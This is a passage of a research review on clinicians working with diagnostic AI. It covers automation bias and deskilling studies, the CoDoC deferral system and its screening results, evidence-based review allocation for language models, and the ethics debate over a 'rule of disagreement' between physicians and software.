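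In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a program once they see that it is wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

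The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated, from 0 to 100, how well the drug worked for each type of patient.

| | First experiment: the drug works | Second experiment: the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
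| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made the labels look right, because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. About 65% of those patients would therefore have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The average physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients would do without the drug. The rating of 51 for the other group looks accurate, but physicians may simply have chosen a number near the middle of the scale, since those in the second experiment gave 47 when the right answer was 0.

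This self-confirming loop can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of every group recovered. The physicians believed the false label and thought the useless drug worked. In the first experiment, physicians with more positive attitudes to AI did not follow the labels significantly more than the rest, so choosing sceptical staff might not help.

The experiments don't show that an AI label is more persuasive than any other, because they included no group with labels from a human expert and no group without labels. Internet volunteers had behaved in much the same way in an earlier study by the same team. The participants were physicians by their own account, and the task involved treatment, not diagnosis. Some trust in the label was also reasonable, since the disease was unknown and the participants had no other information about the patients. Still, the results are a warning to any hospital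 that expects its staff to discover a program's faults just by using it. These physicians learned at once how each patient did, whereas clinicians in practice often wait months to find out, if they find out at all.

### Losing skill after months with software

Relying on software may leave clinicians worse at working without it, even if its advice is good. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

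Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

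All 19 endoscopists were experienced. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex.

Random assignment prevented endoscopists from saving the software for particular patients, but the comparison between the two periods has no similar safeguard. Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or a trend already under way could have caused the fall, and that each period lasted only three months. A group of centres that never adopted the software would have helped to rule out these explanations.

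A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
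| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed clearly better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which could explain how the habit of searching weakens.

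The Norwegian results also don't rule out a loss of skill. The software did not help the experienced group, who may have paid little attention to it and so not become dependent on it. The inexperienced group were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The study didn't count growths under 5 mm, which a less careful search might miss first. For experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with odds of detection anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher, which overlaps with the Polish estimate of 11% to 47% lower.

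Other evidence is mildly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura's team in which detection without the software held steady after the software was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked training with the software to better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six endoscopists.

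All of these studies tested software that marks the screen while the clinician is still searching. Software that shows its findings only after the clinician has decided should pose less risk to search skills, because the clinician still does the whole search alone.

### Which design invites which fault

Most designs carry some risk of both faults, but the evidence suggests that one is usually more likely.

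| Design | More likely fault | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion | Automation bias, especially among inexperienced readers | Dratsch and colleagues; the aneurysm study |
| Second opinion (advice) | Disuse | Cabitza and colleagues; the dog X-ray experiment |
| Post-decision check | Disuse, if false alerts are common | American CAD; Penda's unresolved red alerts |
| Independent reader with human arbitration | Disuse by the arbiters | The London and Stockholm arbiters |
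| Triage | Too little attention to low-scoring cases | Only suggestive, from PRAIM |

Triage could also change how radiologists read the remaining cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a set of high-scoring mammograms contains far more cancers than radiologists are used to, which may unconsciously change how suspicious an image must look before they recall a woman.

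### Remedies

Making clinicians answer first is the most obvious protection against automation bias, but it tends to make them resist the software's advice instead. The radiologists in the dog X-ray experiment rarely changed an answer once they had recorded it, and such resistance does more harm the better the software is. The PULSE study also showed that answering first does not always protect clinicians from automation bias.

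Another approach is to hide the software's opinion unless it disagrees with the clinician. The alerts in PRAIM and Aberdeen worked this way, and readers in both studies rejected many of them, but neither study compared this design with one that always showed the software's opinion. Readers can still be tempted to rely on the software, because those who expect an alert about any missed cancer may be reassured when none appears.

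Showing how certain the software is might help people decide when to trust it. Thomas Dratsch recommended this to RSNA, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these ideas. Explanations may not be enough. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) found that neither explaining the software's suggestions nor priming radiologists beforehand to trust or distrust AI did much to stop them from following wrong suggestions. The pathologists saw which cells the program had counted and still anchored on its worse estimates. Rosbach and colleagues warn that explanations can increase trust whether or not the advice deserves it.

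Telling readers whether a person or a program made the first reading has better support, because Sossavi and colleagues found in a randomized test that it increased corrections. It costs nothing, but it did not stop readers from dismissing 13 cancers. The most practical evidence on reducing disuse comes from Penda's coaching in Kenya, after which officers left fewer red alerts unresolved. Such coaching makes sense only if most alerts are right.

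A service could also hide test cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice in the ordinary worklist. This would measure complacency even in a first-opinion design, where clinicians never record an unaided answer. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that the service should tell clinicians when they have followed bad advice, instead of leaving them to notice. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with one test case in every 200, would see only 25 test cases in that time. A score based on 25 cases is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, so it could reveal a fall from 80% to 20% but not one from 80% to 70%. Pooling the scores of a whole department would reveal smaller changes.

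Test cases with wrong advice can't detect a loss of unaided skill. To detect one, a service could copy the Polish centres and switch the software off for a random share of patients, then track how much the clinicians find without it. Those patients would lose any benefit the software brings, so the share should be no larger than necessary for the measurement.

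## Software as arbiter: the CoDoC deferral system

Clinicians who see a program's advice must choose between its answer and their own, and the experiments with wrong advice show that they often choose badly. Deferral takes this choice away from them by having separate software decide, case by case, whether to use the diagnostic program's answer or a clinician's.

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built such a system, called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). They described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. A survey from late 2026, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, still uses CoDoC as its example of software that assigns cases to a program or a clinician.

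Simpler systems hand over the cases where the program's output is least certain. The one in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) starts with the cases whose scores are closest to 0.5. But a program can be wrong even when its output shows high certainty. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), a program that looked for other illnesses in patients' records showed no uncertainty in 86% of cases, so this rule could hand over at most 14% and barely improved the results. The rule also ignores the clinician, who may be no better than the program on the uncertain cases. The alternative aims to make the program and the human more accurate together. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues.

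### How CoDoC decides

CoDoC learns from past patients, in four steps:

1. For each patient it takes the program's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true outcome from a biopsy or other follow-up.
2. It sorts the patients into four groups: diseased or healthy, and flagged or cleared by the clinician. It then estimates how the program's scores are distributed in each group.
3. At every possible score, it calculates the advantage of deferring to the clinician.
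4. It defers wherever the advantage is positive. Elsewhere the program's answer stands.

CoDoC needs no access to the images or to the program's inner workings (Dvijotham and Cemgil, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, 2023). A hospital can therefore add it to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify.

The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

**λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity**

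The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. The program gives each case a score *z* and flags it if *z* is at least the operating point θ. *p*(*z*, flag | diseased) is the share of all diseased patients who have score *z* and whom the clinician flags, and the other three combinations of clinician decision and disease status are defined similarly. (Scores are continuous, so strictly these are densities.) The advantage of deferring, *A*(*z*), has two forms.

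If *z* is below θ, so that the program would clear the patient:

***A*(*z*) = λ × *p*(*z*, flag | diseased) − (1 − λ) × *p*(*z*, flag | healthy)**

If *z* is θ or higher, so that the program would flag the patient:

***A*(*z*) = (1 − λ) × *p*(*z*, clear | healthy) − λ × *p*(*z*, clear | diseased)**

The formula includes only patients on whom the clinician and the program disagree, because deferring to the clinician changes nothing for the rest. The first term represents the program's errors that the clinician would correct, and the second represents cases the program gets right but the clinician would get wrong.

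In an invented example, the past patients are 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and the operating point and λ are both 0.5. One woman is 0.5% of those with cancer, and 50 women are 0.5% of those without, so this λ allows up to 50 false alarms to find one more cancer.

| Program's score | Program's answer | Women with cancer for whom the clinician disagrees | Healthy women for whom the clinician disagrees | Advantage of deferring | Who decides |
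|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Clear | 2 of 10 | 140 of 7,000 | −0.002 | Program |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Clear | 20 of 40 | 168 of 2,400 | +0.042 | Clinician |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Recall | 6 of 60 | 400 of 570 | +0.005 | Clinician |
| 0.9 and above | Recall | 9 of 90 | 10 of 30 | −0.022 | Program |

In the second row, for example, the advantage is 0.5 × 20/200 − 0.5 × 168/10,000, or about 0.042. The combined system does better than either the program or the clinician:

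| | Cancers found | False alarms | Women a clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 150 (75%) | 600 | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 157 (78.5%) | 498 | 10,200 |
| CoDoC's rule | 164 (82%) | 368 | 3,070 |

A real system would probably do somewhat worse on new patients, because the example judges the rule on the same women who set it.

### Why smoothing helps

An earlier German study of breast screening used a more obvious method, threshold search. It tries many pairs of cutoffs, defers the cases between each pair, and keeps the pair that works best on past patients.

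However, many pairs of cutoffs tie. Suppose the clinician found a cancer at score 0.14 that the program missed, the next disagreement down the scale is a false alarm by the clinician at 0.08, and the clinician and the program agree on every patient in between. Every lower cutoff between 0.08 and 0.14 then gives identical results on the past patients. But new patients will have scores in that range, and the search does not determine how to handle them.

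CoDoC spreads each past case over the neighbouring scores, a technique known as kernel density estimation. This turns the advantage into a smooth curve instead of a row of spikes, and the deferral zone begins and ends where the curve crosses zero. Too much smoothing would blur real differences between scores, so CoDoC chooses the amount by testing several settings on held-out patient data.

Smoothing matters only when data are scarce. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically with large sets of past cases, but that CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases from New York.

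### A choice made before anyone reads

CoDoC is an arbiter in the sense that it decides whether the program's answer or the clinician's stands. It saves reads because it decides from the program's score alone, before any clinician has looked at the case. Human arbiters in screening come in after two readers have disagreed, so they can weigh both opinions and look at the images again, neither of which CoDoC can do.

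CoDoC may lose less accuracy this way than one might expect. In the example, the clinician would clear 9 women with cancer and 10 healthy women whose scores were above 0.9. Recalling all 19 produces about one false alarm per cancer, so the program's recall should stand even if the clinician objects. Below 0.1, the clinician's flags would produce 70 false alarms per cancer, which is more than λ allows. The clinician's answer would not change the decision in either zone, so CoDoC does not need it. In general, an arbiter using only the score and the clinician's yes or no could not beat CoDoC if the operating point suits λ and disease is always more likely when the clinician flags a case. A human arbiter can still do better by noticing something in the image that neither opinion reflects.

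Fixed rules for combining two finished opinions are cruder and more expensive than deferral. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated two such rules for an emergency physician and a program reading chest X-rays. Flagging a finding if either one flagged it gave 90.0% sensitivity and 90.0% specificity. Requiring both to flag it gave 45.0% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Both rules need the physician to read every image, and each settles every disagreement the same way regardless of the program's score.

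### Results in breast screening

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Google's program supplied the scores. When CoDoC deferred, the researchers looked up what the human readers had decided at the time.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
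| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it matched the human readers' cancer detection with 66% less reading and, according to the abstract, 25% fewer false positives. The specificities in the table imply a smaller drop in false positives of about 20%, or roughly 200 women. At a different setting, CoDoC instead detected more cancer, with a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1%.

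Dvijotham and Cemgil say that the system reduced false positives "without missing any true positives". But equal sensitivity means only that the total number of cancers detected was the same. CoDoC could have missed some cancers that the readers had caught and made up for them with others that only the program flagged.

Dvijotham and colleagues call the version that defers to a single reader more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher than double reading's, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 100 fewer false alarms and 13 more missed cancers. They treat the two sensitivities as equivalent because they allow a margin of five points, or about 20 cancers in this group.

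Deferring to double reading resembles the Danish triage design that Elhakim and colleagues simulated, in which software alone cleared the cases with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest. CoDoC adds a method for choosing the cutoffs that accounts for the local readers' mistakes.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with a different program on 7,074 examinations from New York University's hospitals. Specificity rose from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer reads and the same sensitivity of 96.7%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the radiologists each seem to have found 29, so one or two more misses would have changed the sensitivity noticeably. The study counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women whom the radiologist had cleared would seldom have had a biopsy so soon, which makes the radiologists and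 any system that defers to them look more accurate than they are.

### Tuberculosis: three products gained and two did not

CoDoC's other test used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray is used to decide who needs Xpert, a more expensive genetic test of a sputum sample. Three radiologists and five commercial programs had read the images independently.

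| Product | Program alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

With the first three products, CoDoC raised specificity with a very small loss of sensitivity. With the last two, it also raised specificity but lowered sensitivity by a percentage point or more, a trade a hospital could make just by raising the program's threshold.

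Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any other deferral rule could have helped products 4 and 5, the two strongest. They allowed up to ten separate deferral zones and set them using the test patients' own results, which gave deferral an unfair advantage. Deferral still gained almost nothing over the program alone, because the radiologists (89.4% sensitivity, 62.4% specificity) could add little at any score.

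A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting a deferral system. The result would apply only to rules that use the score alone. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still identify cases on which the radiologist does better.

Even where CoDoC reduced false positives, it might cost more than it saves. It required a radiologist's reading for roughly one in three or four people, so avoiding each false positive took at least five readings with product 3 and at least 15 with product 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the local price of an Xpert test and on whether the centre has a radiologist.

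### New machines and new patients

A deferral rule depends on the scores it was derived from. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain scans, notes that such methods assume future patients will resemble those used to set them up. When researchers ran Google's mammography software live in London, its recall rates were well above those expected from older images. The same drift would move cases into and out of CoDoC's deferral zone.

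Drift can be harder to notice when scores fall than when they rise. If a new machine raises every score, more healthy women move into the middle zone and staff soon notice the extra reading. If it lowers every score, cancers fall into the bottom zone, where no one reads the scans, and the service may mistake the lighter workload for an improvement.

Tuning CoDoC on local cases can help when a diagnostic program is used in a new setting. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a program trained partly on British images at an American community screening centre that was not in its training data. The program alone did worse than the radiologists there. After CoDoC was tuned on 8,783 local cases, the combined system raised specificity from the radiologists' 88.0% to 91.2% at the same sensitivity of 50.0%, while radiologists did about half the reading. The radiologists also had three-dimensional images,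 which the program did not.

The diagnostic program did worse than British readers at clearing healthy women over 70. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it made up much of the difference by deferring more of them based on their scores. It still did worse than the readers in this group because it treats a woman of 50 and a woman of 75 the same if they have the same score.

A later system, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), applied a similar rule to scarring of the liver. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.90 at its home hospital but only 0.73 to 0.81 at three others. Adapting it to those hospitals' images raised the scores there to between 0.81 and 0.85, before any deferral.

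Deferral helped less. At the home hospital, the combined system scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the program and 0.91 for the radiologists' reports, differences that could be due to chance. The system referred 36 of 192 patients to the radiologist, whose answer was better than the program's for 23 of them. At a hospital in Lanzhou, the combined system matched the radiologists' score of 0.87 while referring only 26 of 99 patients to them.

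### Clinicians who receive only the hard cases

CoDoC's results depend on the assumption that clinicians will decide deferred cases exactly as before. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each judged nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them.

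Clinicians assessed the first three cases without software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see all of a program's predictions or only some. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message gave no indication either way. The table covers the conditions for which the program's prediction was withheld or would have been.

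| | No software | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions brought the rate of unneeded treatments back to about what it was without software, but clinicians still omitted more needed treatments than without it. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or concentrated on the diseases that did have predictions. The rate of omitted treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although the groups also differed in age and training.

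Because the cases without software always came first, tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. CoDoC also differs in that it withholds the program's whole answer about a single disease, whereas these clinicians saw predictions for some diseases and not for others. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which the software withheld everything or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

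Still, even a modest change in how clinicians read could cancel CoDoC's benefit. In the invented example, clinicians miss 26 of the 100 cancers in the deferred cases. If their misses rose by the same proportion as in this experiment, they would miss 35. The combined system would then find 155 cancers, two fewer than the clinicians would find by reading every case in their usual way.

Like triage, deferral changes the mix of cases that clinicians read, which may alter how readily they recall women. In the example, about 2% of all the women have cancer, compared with 3.3% of those whose cases a clinician reads. A worklist without easy cases might also tire clinicians sooner, and old records cannot show either effect.

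### Cases that no clinician sees

With 0.7 reads per woman instead of 2.1, about two thirds of the women in the English test would have had no human reader. Their results would have come from the program alone, which raises the question of who is responsible for those results.

A deferral system can make serious mistakes on the cases it decides itself. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of bleeding in the brain, found that the software detected all 12 haemorrhages that radiologists missed, and the radiologists detected all 45 that the software missed. Because their mistakes differ so much, using both works very well if both read every scan. Under a deferral rule, any of those 45 patients with a low enough score would have gone home without a radiologist seeing the scan. The software also flagged 12.65% of the patients without a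 bleed, compared with the radiologists' 0.17%, so letting it decide high-scoring cases alone would have caused many false alarms.

A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may also notice other diseases that the program was not built to find. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge this, but their study does not count such findings in the radiologist's favor.

Using CoDoC also stops a service from collecting some of the data needed to retune it, because retuning requires clinicians' decisions on cases at every score, and clinicians record none for the cases the program decides itself. The service could send clinicians a random sample of those cases, mixed in with the deferred ones. Clinicians could then no longer assume that every case on their list was hard, which is a further benefit.

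However, such a sample would detect few missed cancers. The program in the example clears 7,010 women on its own, including 10 with cancer. A 5% sample would contain about 350 women, of whom an average of 0.5 would have cancer, and clinicians would miss most of those cancers anyway. The service would have to rely on interval cancers, which can take up to three years to appear in England.

The rule is harder to set for rare diseases. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred past cases, but a few hundred unselected women in breast screening would include only a handful of cancers. The New York data used to tune CoDoC included 26 cancers. If the program missed about one in eight of them, as it did in the test set, the lower edge of the deferral zone depended on three or four women. Smoothing makes good use of so few cases but can't add the information they lack.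 *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that a program's confidence can be less reliable for uncommon conditions even when it looks reliable overall, and that letting the program abstain then harms patients who have those conditions.

Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical because it used only historical data. Google released the code, but its *Repository for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians (CoDoC)* (2023) forbids clinical use. The Spanish screening trial, in which radiologists did not have to read low-scoring mammograms, came closer to live use, though CoDoC did not set the score cutoff.

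### Judging the evidence instead of the clinician

CoDoC needs a score that rises and falls with the chance of disease, which language models often lack. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of models that interpret medical images, in which the models' stated confidence averaged 82–97% when they were wrong.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues propose another signal for deciding which diagnoses a clinician should review in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (November 2026). A small language model, which a hospital can run on its own computers, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rates on a five-level scale whether the findings are sufficient to support any diagnosis, without seeing its earlier diagnosis or reasoning. The system turns the probabilities of the five levels into a score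 between 0 and 1. It accepts the diagnoses in the better-supported half of cases and sends the other cases to a clinician.

Before the system goes live, the hospital tests it on 120 to 300 of the hospital's own cases. The results must show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. If 150 of 300 test cases are accepted, at most three of those diagnoses can be wrong. A system that fails can repeat each consultation five times and use the consensus, which takes five times as much computation. If that fails too, clinicians review every case.

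| Cases | Right overall | Right in the accepted half | Outcome of the check in 200 simulated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with one of seven acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | Nearly always passed with one run |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | Usually needed five runs |
| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | Clinicians reviewed everything, even with a 90% target |
| 181 with liver cancer | 92.3% | 98.9% | Clinicians reviewed everything in 72% of tests |

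In the first group, the system sent 85 of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses to clinicians. The check also stopped the system where the model was not good enough, as CoDoC's tuberculosis analysis does in a different way. For the cases from many specialties, using a much stronger model raised the share of correct diagnoses in the accepted half to 86.1%, which was still too low to pass the check.

The liver results depended on a human opinion already in the notes. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.5%, and without any imaging reports it fell to 84.6%. Running the model five times did not solve this, because it repeated the same mistake each time.

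Unlike CoDoC, this method has no information about the clinician. It sends cases to review because the evidence seems limited, without checking whether a person would do better with the same evidence. No clinicians took part in the simulations, and Qiu and colleagues counted the computing saved but not the time that reviewing half the cases would take.

They recommend showing the reviewing clinician the findings and a warning of low reliability, and hiding the model's diagnosis by default. Hiding it should keep the clinician from anchoring on an answer that is more likely than usual to be wrong. The warning still needs testing, since clinicians in the respiratory study left out more treatments when they saw only a message that the program was deferring.

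## A human tie-breaker: the proposed rule of disagreement

CoDoC can let a program's answer stand even if no clinician has seen the case. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule that keeps a physician responsible for every diagnosis. The physician makes a diagnosis, and software then gives a second opinion. If the two agree, the physician goes ahead. If they disagree, another physician must give an opinion.

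They call this the "rule of disagreement". It closely resembles the supporting reader that de Vries and colleagues simulated in Aberdeen, but Kempt and Nagel intend it for medicine in general. They justify it on grounds of responsibility rather than accuracy.

### The argument from responsibility

The argument runs as follows:

1. The physician in charge settles the final diagnosis and answers for it.
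2. If a colleague reaches the same diagnosis, the physician has good grounds to go ahead, even if both later turn out to be wrong.
3. If a colleague reaches a different diagnosis, the physician can't just dismiss it. The colleague is equally qualified and has the same evidence, so the physician needs a justification for whichever diagnosis they choose.
4. Two physicians can find that justification by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or they may realise that they need another test.
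5. Software can't take part in such an exchange. It relies on correlations in its training data, and methods for explaining its output leave the physician to supply the interpretation.
6. The physician is therefore stuck. Rejecting the software's answer means dismissing a second opinion without showing what is wrong with it, and accepting it means acting on a diagnosis that nobody can justify.
7. Another physician can give reasons and share responsibility, so another physician should settle the matter. If the software agrees, there is nothing to settle, and its answer can count as supporting evidence.

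Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before discussing it. They argue that the physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The comparison is less convincing if the colleague left a full written explanation, because the physician could then check the reasoning against the patient's results and adopt the diagnosis responsibly. The obstacle therefore seems to be the missing reasons, and language models can now supply reasons and answer objections. But they still respond poorly to objections. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, one model changed its answer after almost any objection, and another rejected most of the correct ones. A model that changed its answer only for good reasons would remove much of the case for calling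 another physician.

### Two rival approaches

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, set the rule beside two alternatives.

| Approach | Who settles a disagreement | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | The software | Speed, and accuracy if the software is better | The physician may be unable to explain the decision to the patient |
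| Overruling | The physician in charge | Speed and clear responsibility | The physician may reject correct advice |
| Rule of disagreement | Another physician, in discussion with the first | Two people can give reasons and share responsibility | Delay and cost |

Supporters of deference also have reservations. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch, for example, argue that a physician who wants to believe what is most likely true should follow a superior program, but they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care.

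The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output, and World Health Organization guidance is similar. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such documents let people overrule software without specifying when they should. A hospital could therefore comply with them and still follow Kempt and Nagel's rule, which governs what a physician does before overruling the software.

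### A patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case to criticize all three approaches. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but it is small and lies in a minor artery.

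A hypothetical program called PE-TER, whose recommendations are about as good as clinicians', advises a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small embolism. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. An untreated embolism can be fatal, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and a clot this small may not need treatment. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question.

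Parker and PE-TER may both be partly right. The program can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard their worries about bleeding. After seeing the program's advice, Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first.

There may also be no single correct answer for another physician to find. Both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. The right balance depends partly on what the patient values.

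Pozzi and colleagues add that the disagreement is useful because it shows that the case is uncertain, and it may prompt another test, a different dose or a fuller conversation with the patient. Calling another physician could delay urgent treatment, and that physician might propose a third option. They conclude that no standard procedure can suit every disagreement.

### What defenders of the rule can reply

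Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses, and Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis. It was Pozzi and colleagues who extended the rule to treatment. Limiting the rule to diagnoses defends it against this case but excludes treatment, where clinicians may need the most help. In the first Kenyan study, physicians found errors in more treatment plans than diagnoses.

A better reply is that the two physicians could discuss the case and settle on the short course together, without the second having to pick a side. This is the kind of exchange Kempt and Nagel want.

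The objection about delay is weak in this example, because Parker plans to wait and watch, and if that is safe, there is time to phone a colleague. The objection would be much stronger if the patient were deteriorating. Kempt and Nagel already allow an exception where no doctor is available, because the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility. The same reasoning would support an exception for emergencies.

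Defenders can also agree that disagreement is informative and argue that the rule makes someone act on it, which clinicians often don't do when left to their own discretion. The radiologists who read dog X-rays rarely changed their minds when the software disagreed with them. Pozzi and colleagues list many sensible responses to a disagreement but offer no way to ensure that a busy doctor considers any of them.

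### Mistakes that both make

A harder objection to answer is that agreement proves little if the physician and the software are both wrong, as Pozzi and colleagues note. Other researchers call this situation "false confirmation". In that case the rule does nothing, and the physician may be more confident in the mistake than before.

The first prostate study by Chen and colleagues, in which radiologists answered before seeing the software's advice, gives an idea of how common this can be. The published figures imply these totals:

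| | Readings | Radiologist right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and software agreed | 419 | 307 | 307 |
| Radiologist and software disagreed | 181 | 72 | 109 |

Under the rule, a second radiologist would have read 30% of the scans. Even if the second radiologist had made no mistakes, 112 of the radiologists' 221 errors would have remained, because the software had made the same errors.

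In this study, the rule would have been more accurate than deferring to the software only if the second radiologist had settled more than 60% of the disputed readings correctly. The radiologists were right 63% of the time overall, and disputed scans are probably harder than average, so deferring to the software might have been just as accurate and much cheaper. Always overruling the software would have been the least accurate option. The scans in this study were difficult, and shared errors should be rarer on easier ones.

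A low rate of disagreement makes the rule cheap, but it may occur because the language model has seen the physician's diagnosis and repeated it. A hospital using the rule should therefore hide the diagnosis from the model.

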